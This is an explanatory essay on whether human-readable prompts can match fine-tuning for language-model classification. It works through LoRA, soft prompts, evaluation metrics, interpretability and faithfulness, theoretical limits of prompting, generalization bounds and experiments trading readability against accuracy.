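# Whether readable prompts can match fine-tuning, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

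## Prompts, weight updates and what counts as interpretable

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. An organisation can adapt the model to a particular job by putting written instructions in front of each input, or by training it further on examples of the job, which changes the weights. People can read the instructions, check them against a policy and correct a sentence, which they cannot do with a weight change. However, weight changes have often given more accurate results. The question is whether readable instructions can match further training, and whether readability has to reduce accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from classification, where the model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes and mistakes are easy to count.

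### One task, several ways to adapt a model

Suppose a phone company wants a model to sort customer messages into three classes: billing, technical and cancellation. Its staff might start by writing an instruction that tells the model to assign each message to one class, and to treat a dispute about a charge as billing even if the customer threatens to leave. Software places this instruction before every message, and the model replies with a class name. The instruction is a readable prompt, which means it is written in ordinary language and the model's weights stay fixed. The company stores only the text. If a supervisor notices that refund requests after an outage keep going to the wrong team, she can add a sentence about them. The staff can also use prompt optimization, in which a program tries many instructions and keeps the one that scores best on messages they have already sorted.

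Prompting with an instruction alone is called zero-shot prompting. The staff could also paste in demonstrations, which are sorted messages, each followed by its class. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could take in at once. Demonstrations don't change the weights, and anyone can read them, but they show only how each message was classified, so the reader has to guess the rule.

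Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. The company collects, say, 5,000 messages that staff have sorted. Training runs the model on a batch of them, measures how much probability it gave to the correct classes, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, then repeats the process many times. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so the change contains as many numbers as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, this meant a separate 350-gigabyte file for each task.

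A fine-tuned classifier also needs a way to give its answer. The older method replaces the part of the network that produces words with a classification head, a small new layer with one output per class. The head's weights start out random and are trained along with the rest of the network. The newer method keeps the word-producing part and trains the model to answer with a chosen word for each class. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) got better overall results from the newer method with only 16 labelled examples. They also cite earlier work in which the advantage disappeared once examples were plentiful.

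LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the stored change much smaller. A network's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. Take a square matrix with 12,288 numbers on a side, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3. It holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was, and training then moves only A and B. Afterwards the company can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its original speed. On GPT-3 this cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Accuracy did not suffer in the authors' tests: on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA, against a previously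 published 86.4 with full fine-tuning. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, still starts from the same definition. A LoRA file is small, but it is no easier to read than a large one.

Soft prompts fall between written prompts and weight updates. A language model converts each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the model, placed a few extra vectors in front of the input, and trained only those vectors on labelled examples. For Google's T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. At that model size, soft prompts (100 vectors long by default) matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks. The vectors serve as a prompt but need not correspond to any words. Patel, Wang and colleagues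 (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, write that replacing each vector with the nearest real word produces gibberish, and that using this gibberish as the prompt loses the gain in accuracy. They consider soft prompts closer to a constrained form of fine-tuning than to clever prompting. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that no method yet translates soft prompts reliably into ordinary language.

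### Three scores that can disagree

The company needs a score to compare a prompt with a fine-tuned model, and the choice of score can determine which one ranks higher. Suppose it tests a classifier, A, on 1,000 messages, mostly about billing, whose classes are known.

| True class | Sent to billing | Sent to technical | Sent to cancellation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 720 | 40 | 40 | 800 |
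| Technical | 30 | 120 | 0 | 150 |
| Cancellation | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 760 | 160 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that went to the right place, which here is (720 + 120 + 40) / 1,000, or 0.88. Balanced accuracy, as scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines it, is the average recall across classes, where recall is the share of a class's messages that the classifier found. Recall is 0.90 for billing, 0.80 for technical and 0.80 for cancellation, so balanced accuracy is 0.83.

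Only half of the 80 messages in the cancellation queue belong there, which neither number shows. Precision is the share of messages sent to a class that belong to it, so for cancellation it is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is low if either one is low. For a single class, it equals twice the number of correct messages divided by the sum of the number sent to the class and the number that belong to it. F1 is 0.92 for billing, 0.77 for technical and 0.62 for cancellation. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, 0.77, and a class of 50 messages counts in it as much as a class of 800.

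Another classifier, B, sends doubtful messages to billing. It correctly routes 790 billing messages and puts 5 in each of the other queues. It also correctly routes 90 of the technical messages and 25 of the cancellations, and sends the rest to billing. Its accuracy is 0.91, better than A's, but its balanced accuracy is 0.70, far worse than A's. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.77. A company that mainly wants its staff to move fewer messages by hand would choose B, while one that loses a customer with every missed cancellation would choose A.

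Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, adds two cautions about comparing results from different papers. First, researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two can differ by as much as 0.5, and on the example here they rank A and B in opposite orders, though by less than half a point out of 100. Second, some metrics depend on the mix of classes in the test set. If the three kinds of message arrived in equal numbers and A misclassified the same share of each kind as before, its accuracy would fall from 0.88 to 0.83, but its balanced accuracy would not change. Macro-F1 also depends on the mix, so macro-F1 scores from different test sets are not directly comparable.

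### What "interpretable" runs together

Researchers don't agree on how to score interpretability, or even on what it is. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. For prompts, it helps to separate three properties: whether people can read the text, whether the text is faithful to what the model does, and whether people can control the model by editing the text.

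Readability is the easiest to establish, since one can ask a person to read the prompt. Researchers who need to test thousands of prompts often use perplexity instead. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the prompt given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and strings of unrelated tokens have high perplexity. It is a rough proxy, because a reader can still learn nothing about the task from common words in a likely order. A forty-page prompt in plain English is also hard to interpret, because no one can hold all of it in mind. Lipton makes the same point about rules, noting that a long enough list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

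Faithfulness is a harder requirement, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as accurately representing the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an interpretation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, which would misdescribe how the first model computes them. A text can therefore help people predict what a model will do (simulatability) without being faithful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also distinguishes usefulness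 for prediction from faithfulness to the model's internals.

Control means that an edit changes the model's behaviour in the intended way and no other. If the supervisor adds her sentence about outage refunds, those messages should move to the right queue and the rest should stay where they are. But the model may ignore the sentence, or the new wording may change how it sorts messages that have nothing to do with refunds. The second failure can happen because models can react strongly to how a prompt is laid out. Mosbach and colleagues describe prompting with demonstrations as highly sensitive to format and order.

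A readable prompt has the first property by definition. Whether it has the second, faithfulness, depends on what the text is supposed to be faithful to. Patel and colleagues use the word for the match between a trained prompt and its rendering in words. An ordinary written prompt meets that standard perfectly, since the model receives exactly those words. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is much stricter, because the text must reflect how the model reaches its answer. The model turns the instruction into vectors and passes them, together with the customer's message, through many layers of weights that nobody can read. The instruction might tell the model to choose cancellation only when a customer asks to end the contract, while the model responds mostly to the word "cancel". That would give the right answer for most messages and the wrong one for "please don't cancel my appointment", and reading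 the prompt would not reveal the difference. The same prompt may also produce different labels when given to a different model, so it cannot by itself describe how either model arrives at them.

The prompt describes the task the company has asked for, so a manager can check the request against company policy, and an auditor can see whether it contains a rule that it should not. It differs from a small decision tree, where the written rules are the computation and a person can follow them by hand to the same answer every time. A person can also sort messages by hand from a prompt, but how often they agree with the model has to be measured. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point against Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking before anyone relies on it. For prompts, the check is to edit the text and see which outputs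 change.

### The older dispute over accuracy and interpretability

The belief that readable methods must be less accurate is older than language models. In a well-known statement of it, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) wrote that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict", and he equated simplicity with interpretability. He graded the decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave the random forest, which combines the votes of perhaps 100 such trees, each built with some randomness, A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. The forest had an error rate of 3.4% on a data set of printed letters, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, and 2.9% on breast cancer data, compared with 5.9%. Breiman advised getting accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method worked.

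Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past offences. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict rearrest. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate.

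Rudin later offered an explanation based on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, his observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. This happens when data are noisy, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the answer. Breiman's trees were also less accurate than they could have been, because his 1984 algorithm used rules of thumb to choose its questions and did not search for the best tree. One of Breiman's own results fits her account. On diabetes data, even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, and a single tree did almost as well, at 25.3%.

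Rudin's argument supports readable methods less strongly for text. She classes language and computer vision as problems that are not noisy, and grants that very complex neural networks dominate both. A customer message also has no ready-made columns of meaningful features. In any case, Breiman and Rudin were comparing simple models with complex ones, whereas a prompted language model has just as many weights as a fine-tuned one. Only the part that the company adds for its own task is simple, so neither author's evidence shows how much accuracy a company gives up by keeping that part in words.

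### Best against best, and like against like

Studies comparing prompting with fine-tuning often answer different questions. Some compare the best available prompted model with the best fine-tuned one. Lester and colleagues quote an early example on SuperGLUE: GPT-3 with demonstrations scored 71.8, while a fine-tuned T5-XXL with a sixteenth as many weights scored 89.3. A company choosing among all the models it can afford needs this comparison, but it is weak evidence about prompting itself, because the two systems also differed in design, original training and the number of labelled examples they used. When Lester and colleagues tried GPT-3's text prompts on their own T5 models, the models scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly, as new models change the best score on one side or the other.

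The other kind of study holds the model and the labelled examples fixed. In a same-model comparison, the prompted and fine-tuned versions start from identical weights, and in a same-label comparison, both methods learn from the same labelled examples. Either condition can hold without the other, but a test of prompting against fine-tuning needs both. Earlier studies had concluded that prompting with demonstrations handles unfamiliar kinds of input better than fine-tuning does, but most had compared very large prompted models, such as GPT-3, with fine-tuned models as small as 350 million weights. Mosbach and colleagues instead used one family of models, OPT, at seven sizes, and gave each method the same number of examples, usually 16. The two methods did about equally well on familiar inputs. The team then trained on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested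 on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on words the two sentences share. The fine-tuned models averaged 11 points higher than the prompted ones at 13 billion weights, but 2 points lower at 30 billion.

Even that study tested demonstrations rather than written instructions, and 16 examples is far fewer than most companies would use for fine-tuning. It is also hard to compare a hand-written instruction with fine-tuning on the same number of labelled examples. The instruction nominally uses none, but its author may have read hundreds of messages before writing it. Prompt optimization avoids this problem because the search program can use exactly the same data as fine-tuning. The phone company could run this comparison itself by using its 5,000 sorted messages for both a prompt search and LoRA on the same model, then scoring the two results on messages not used in either.

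## What theory says a prompt can and cannot make a fixed model do

Theory can put some limits on how the phone company's comparison might turn out. A good prompt may not exist, the search may miss one that does, or the prompt it finds may do well on the 5,000 sorted messages but badly on new ones. Researchers have proved results about each of these problems, but most of the proofs rely on assumptions that a real model may not meet.

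### What a prefix does to attention

Most large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention head scores the tokens available to it and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then outputs an average of vectors computed from those tokens, with each token counted according to its share. The model's weights determine the scores.

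Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how far anything placed in front of the input can alter this calculation. They studied prefix-tuning, which trains vectors in front of the input at every layer of the network, whereas a soft prompt has them only at the first layer. Every written prompt is equivalent to some soft prompt, and every soft prompt to some prefix, so a written prompt cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

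Suppose the prefix is a single vector that takes a share a of the attention. The share of every other token then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a. If the head's output was t without the prefix, it becomes

a·v + (1 − a)·t

where v is a vector that depends on the prefix and not on the input. The prefix therefore pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the input affects only how hard it pushes. Suppose that in "please don't cancel my appointment" a head gives "cancel" a share of 0.6 and "appointment" a share of 0.2. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 0.3 and 0.1, so "cancel" still counts three times as much. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves and reverse the order.

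Petrov and colleagues used small transformers to test what this means for new tasks. They trained a single-head model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning got 0%. They trained another model on four tasks without telling it which one to do, and a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix also combined two known skills, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. When the new task was to count how often each digit appeared, the prefix got 1%. They concluded that a prefix can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. A large model has probably already learned something close to sorting customer messages by topic, so the company's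 task looks well suited to prompting.

The exact result covers one attention layer. In a deeper network, the push changes what the next layer receives and can alter attention there, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov concedes that these findings did not rigorously prove that prompting is limited.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. A network trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a distribution over tasks and uses the text so far as evidence about which one it faces. A prompt supplies some of that evidence, so it can single out a task only if the predictor already gives that task some probability. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits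 of prompting can only be overcome by changing the weights.

### Models that a prompt can control completely

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that one attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given the right prefix. The prefix works as a lookup table in which each vector stores a location among the possible inputs and the desired output at that location. An input attends most to the entries nearest to it, so the head returns an average of the outputs stored for similar inputs. For functions that turn a sequence of T vectors into another sequence, T + 2 layers are enough.

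The table can become enormous. In the proof, the prefix length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where m is the dimension of the sphere and must be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by 2^378, a number with 114 digits. When training adjusts the weights instead, the number of trained parameters typically grows as ε^−m, which at m = 8 means a factor of 256. A better proof might shorten the prefix, as Petrov and colleagues point out. They also say that training on real data is unlikely to produce the weights they assumed.

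Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting can be Turing complete, meaning that one fixed transformer can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt. Their prompts are made of ordinary discrete tokens, but they encode programs for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. A typical instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, or jumps to another instruction if the current digit is 1. They designed the transformer's weights to run such programs, and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that goes only to the highest-scoring tokens. The transformer must also write out intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier work had shown that without these steps, a transformer cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

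These results are compatible with the limit on attention. Petrov explains that in his construction, the input tokens attend to the prompt and never need to attend differently to one another. The prompt supplies the table or the program, and the weights already contain the mechanism for using it. It is an open question whether models trained on internet text contain such a mechanism.

Later work shows a trade-off between the demands on the model and those on the prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens needed by giving the model's first layer a special activation function. Hsu and Lai (2026) instead relaxed the demands on the model, proving in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness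 condition. Only the soft prompt is fitted to the function, and it may need many vectors or vectors with large entries.

Soft prompts also have firm limits on small models. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, constructed data sets that no soft prompt of any length can make a single-layer model memorize. As *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates the theorem, such a data set needs only two input-output pairs, provided that the layer has one head and its matrices meet certain conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that one-layer, one-head transformers can be universal, but that the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorize any data set grows exponentially with the required precision.

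None of the positive results guarantees a prompt that a supervisor could read. A lookup table of vectors or a program for a two-tape machine is no easier to check against company policy than a LoRA file.

### Limits on prompts made of words

Written prompts are also limited in number. Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of V tokens, which allows V one-token prompts but V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token input. If V is 3, there are 3 prompts for 27 assignments. There are as many prompts as assignments only when the prompts are V tokens long, the length of a list of all the answers. A short instruction can therefore replace such a list only if the answers follow a pattern that the model can apply.

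In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that for some sets of queries, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers from written prompts of reasonable length, even though soft prompts can do so in other settings. They also proved that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, even with a single labelled example. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can find the best prompt in every case, but a search can still find a good prompt for an ordinary task.

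Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later parts of the answer. A prompt that is far too long outweighs the query, so the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. These theorems matter less for classification, where the model reads a whole message and returns one word, because the first applies to long answers and the second to answers longer than the query.

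### From labelled examples to new ones

The limited number of written prompts becomes an advantage when the company asks whether a prompt's score will hold up on new messages. A search picks a prompt because it scored well on the labelled examples, so that score is likely to be too flattering. The more prompts the search could have picked, the greater the risk. Let H be the set of all prompts it could pick, |H| their number, and n the number of labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source as future messages. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt in H satisfies

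error on new messages ≤ error on the examples + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 prompts of 100 tokens, so ln|H| is 100 × 10.82, or 1,082. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is √((1,082 + 3) / 20,000), or about 0.23. If the chosen prompt misclassifies 5% of the examples, the company can be 95% confident that the prompt will misclassify no more than 28% of new messages.

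This calculation treats every string of tokens alike, though nearly all of them are gibberish. A prior, which is a probability distribution over prompts chosen before anyone looks at the labels, can do better. The term ln|H| becomes ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the chosen prompt. A language model can supply the prior. Suppose that it gives each token of an ordinary instruction a probability of about 1 in 20, which corresponds to a perplexity of 20. Each token then costs ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 100 tokens cost 300 instead of 1,082. The last term falls to about 0.12. The saving matters more when there are fewer labels, especially if the prompt is also short:

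| Labelled examples | 100 tokens, all strings alike | 100 tokens of likely text | 10 tokens of likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 1.65 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

A value above 1 guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Applying the same count to the LoRA update described earlier, which has about 98,000 numbers for one matrix, gives 7.4 for 10,000 examples if each number takes 16 bits. This method therefore cannot guarantee that LoRA will do well on new messages, though it may still do so.

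In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied a closely related bound, from the PAC-Bayes family, to real prompts. They used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, and took their prior from the language model LLaMA-7B. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6%, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. The best earlier guarantee of the same kind for a trained network was 93.0%. When the team replaced some labels with random ones, accuracy fell on the training images as well as the test images, which suggests that the prompts could not memorize the random labels.

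A classifier can have a tighter guarantee and still be less accurate. With only 20 labelled images per class from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the prompt's error was guaranteed to be at most 63.4%. The bound for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features, was well above 100% and therefore useless, but the probe misclassified 3.8% of the test images and the prompt 13.8%. The guarantees also depend on CLIP not having been trained on the labelled images, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check. When they made the search favour text to which LLaMA assigned high probability, the prompts did not become much more coherent.

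That method gives no useful bound on the error with fewer than about 1,000 examples, according to Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They improved it by first telling the language model that the text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech, which makes relevant prompts more probable. They then searched for prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 150 to 300 labelled comments. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7% on those comments but 14.1% on the test set, and its bound was useless. A search that minimized the bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% on the comments and 11.2% on the test set, with a bound of 46.8%. The short prompt may not be better, because the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

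Yu and colleagues showed that long prompts can go wrong in this way. In the worst case, the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to prompt length. For 10,000 examples and a vocabulary of 50,000, their theorem implies that there is a transformer and a source of data for which some prompt of about 4,600 tokens will probably look excellent on the examples and fail on almost everything else. They built that transformer for the proof, so the figure is not a safe limit for real models.

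The company can get a guarantee more simply by setting some messages aside. If it tests one finished classifier on 200 messages that it did not use to choose the classifier, the last term of the bound is about 0.09, whether the classifier uses a prompt or LoRA. A short, likely prompt offers some assurance even when the search has used every label, which helps most when labels are too scarce to set any aside.

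### Whether a readable prompt is among the good solutions

All these bounds start from the error on the labelled examples, so they help only if some readable prompt does well there. The Rashomon effect, on which Rudin based her case for simple models, gives one reason to expect this. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions this set must contain a simpler model. Roughly, if every model in a larger class has a simple one nearby, then a large enough region of good models will include a simple one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats their rule of thumb that the Rashomon set is likely to be large if many different algorithms perform about equally well.

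For prompts, the larger class would be everything that fine-tuning can make the model do, and the simple models would be the same network with different readable instructions. There would have to be many good ways of sorting the messages, not just many good settings of the weights, because networks with different weights can give identical answers. Readable prompts would also have to come close to at least one of those ways of sorting. Suppose a fine-tuned model misclassifies 5% of messages and the company would accept 7%. A prompt that gives the same answers as that model on 98% of messages is certain to be good enough, because it can add at most 2 percentage points of error.

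No theorem guarantees that such a prompt exists for a given pretrained model. The experiments by Petrov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one exists for tasks that need new attention patterns, because no prompt may be able to produce any of the good solutions. The argument is more promising where the model already has the relevant skills and the labels are noisy, which is when Rudin expects many good models to exist. The company's labels would be noisy if experienced staff often disagreed about where a message belongs.

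## Experiments that trade readability against accuracy

No theorem settles whether a good readable prompt exists for a given model and task, so researchers have looked for one by experiment. They search for an accurate prompt twice, first without restrictions and then requiring readable text, and compare the accuracy. Most of the models in these studies have between 82 million and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and their size affects the results.

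### Effective prompts that read as nonsense

Early searches ignored readability. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to know what BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks in text, could already do without fine-tuning. They placed a few extra tokens and a blank after each input and took the model's guess for the blank as its answer. For a film review, a guess such as "marvelous" counted as positive. The extra tokens were the same for every review. To improve one of them, the program computes a gradient, which is the direction in which that token's vector would have to move to make the correct answers more probable. It then scores every word in the vocabulary by the product

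(vector of the word) · (gradient)

which estimates how much swapping in that word would help. The program tests the 10 or 100 most promising words on labelled examples, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

The team tested this on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative and that nearly every study of this kind uses. The best string for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten words "this movie was" and 96.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The program also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative, while the handwritten version used one fixed word for each class, so the nonsense string may not account for the whole 6-point gain.

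*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched for prompts with reinforcement learning instead of gradients. A small network generates a prompt of two or five tokens, one token at a time. The program scores the prompt by how well RoBERTa-large classifies labelled examples with it, then adjusts the network to make high-scoring prompts more likely. With 16 training examples per class, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven data sets, compared with 69.5% for fine-tuning and 68.6% for handwritten prompts. On four other data sets, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 84.1% compared with 68.0% for the five-token prompts. Three of those four have 6 to 14 classes, and therefore more training examples in total.

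Most of these prompts were nonsense too. The string "imentariesariesaryary" could reach 80% on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. But for sentiment, the search often returned intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "profoundly", which make an opinion word likely to come next. Deng and colleagues tried "Absolutely" alone as a prompt, which is readable but does not describe the task. RoBERTa-large scored 91.7% on SST-2 with it, close to the 92.5% it scored with the best searched prompts.

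### Soft prompts that resemble ordinary text

Text that looks sensible can also mislead. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million weights. They picked a text in advance and trained each soft prompt to minimize

task loss + γ × distance

where the distance is between the soft prompt's vectors and the vectors of the words in the chosen text, and γ was 0.01. The 62 texts had nothing to do with the tasks. About half were definitions of other tasks and the rest were random sentences. After training, the team replaced each vector with the nearest word to see how the prompt read.

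Nearly all the words in the prompts matched the chosen text, and accuracy hardly changed, falling on average from 92.4% to 91.9% on SST-2 and from 88.1% to 87.3% on AG News. One soft prompt that read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy. Another read as a line of computer code. The average loss was about the same whether the prompts were steered towards a correct definition of the task or towards irrelevant text.

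Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that the network's layers can turn small differences between those vectors into very different behaviour. Consistent with this explanation, the loss of accuracy on SST-2 shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest. They warn that a vendor could present a harmless description of a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly. This risk arises when a method trains vectors and then reports the nearest words as their meaning, so a company that writes its own prompt does not face it.

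### Rewarding low perplexity

Patel and colleagues tried to make readability part of the search for a prompt. They required a trained prompt to be faithful, meaning that it matches its rendering in words, and scrutable, meaning that people can understand those words. They proposed measuring faithfulness by the distance between the prompt's vectors and the nearest word vectors, or by how much the model's outputs or its performance on the task change when the words replace the vectors. Distance alone is not enough, because Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts that lie close to words describing something other than the prompt's task. Patel and colleagues measured scrutability by the words' perplexity under the language model GPT-2 XL.

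To guarantee faithfulness, they searched only for prompts made of real tokens, and planned to minimize

task loss + λ × perplexity

where λ sets how much readability counts. They first tried a method called PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts Made Easy". PEZ keeps a soft prompt in the background. At each step it rounds the vectors to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the unrounded vectors. This failed even without the perplexity term. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the small model T5-small reached 62% with its best soft prompt but only 38% with PEZ, the same as with no prompt at all.

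The team then added a perplexity term to RLPrompt's reward. They ran the search on SST-2 with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million weights.

| Prompt length | What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Task only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 tokens | Task and low perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |
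| 15 tokens | Task only | 0.78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station Strength … |
| 15 tokens | Task and low perplexity | 0.69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager … |
| 15 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Options Info Info Info … |

Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. Adding the perplexity term lowered accuracy by 10 points for short prompts and 9 for long ones, but the sample prompts became very little more readable. A reader learns no more about film reviews from "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" than from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". The longer prompt lowered its perplexity by repeating itself, because a language model that has just read "Manager" several times assigns a higher probability to seeing it again. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts remained disconnected from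 the task and that perplexity may be a flawed proxy. The experiment therefore measured how much accuracy fell when perplexity was reduced, but produced no readable prompt whose accuracy could be compared.

The two scores of 0.50 are even weaker evidence about readability, because guessing between two classes would give the same score and a search rewarded only for perplexity receives no information about the task. The other scores are single values without error bars, and the table includes no handwritten prompt for comparison. Both of the five-token prompts that kept some accuracy end in an intensifier from Deng and colleagues' list, and that word may account for most of the accuracy they kept.

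Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, found the opposite effect with a similar objective. Their method, FluentPrompt, updates the prompt's vectors by gradient, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and rounds each vector to the nearest token after every step. The noise helps it find many different prompts. It minimizes

(1 − λ) × task loss − λ × log(probability of the prompt)

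where a less probable prompt is a less fluent one. The team ran it on GPT-2 large with ten-token prompts, and compared the best of five values of λ, 0.003, with no fluency term. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2, from 74.6% to 76.4% on AG News, and from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon product reviews.

Restricting which prompts are allowed cannot improve a perfect search's score on its training examples. The gains therefore suggest that the unrestricted search missed good prompts or that its prompts overfitted the labelled examples. It clearly did badly on the Amazon reviews, where its prompts averaged no better than the 75.8% scored by an empty prompt.

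These ten-token prompts were still far from fluent. Their perplexity was roughly 20,000 to 35,000, while an ordinary sentence might have a perplexity of 20. Some five-token prompts had much lower perplexity. On SST-2, the words "Kubrick, 'The Shining" had a perplexity of 13 and gave 87.5% accuracy, while a nonsense string with a perplexity above a million gave 87.6%. For Amazon reviews, the word "scathing" followed by blank lines gave 83.1%, compared with 82.2% for the nonsense string.

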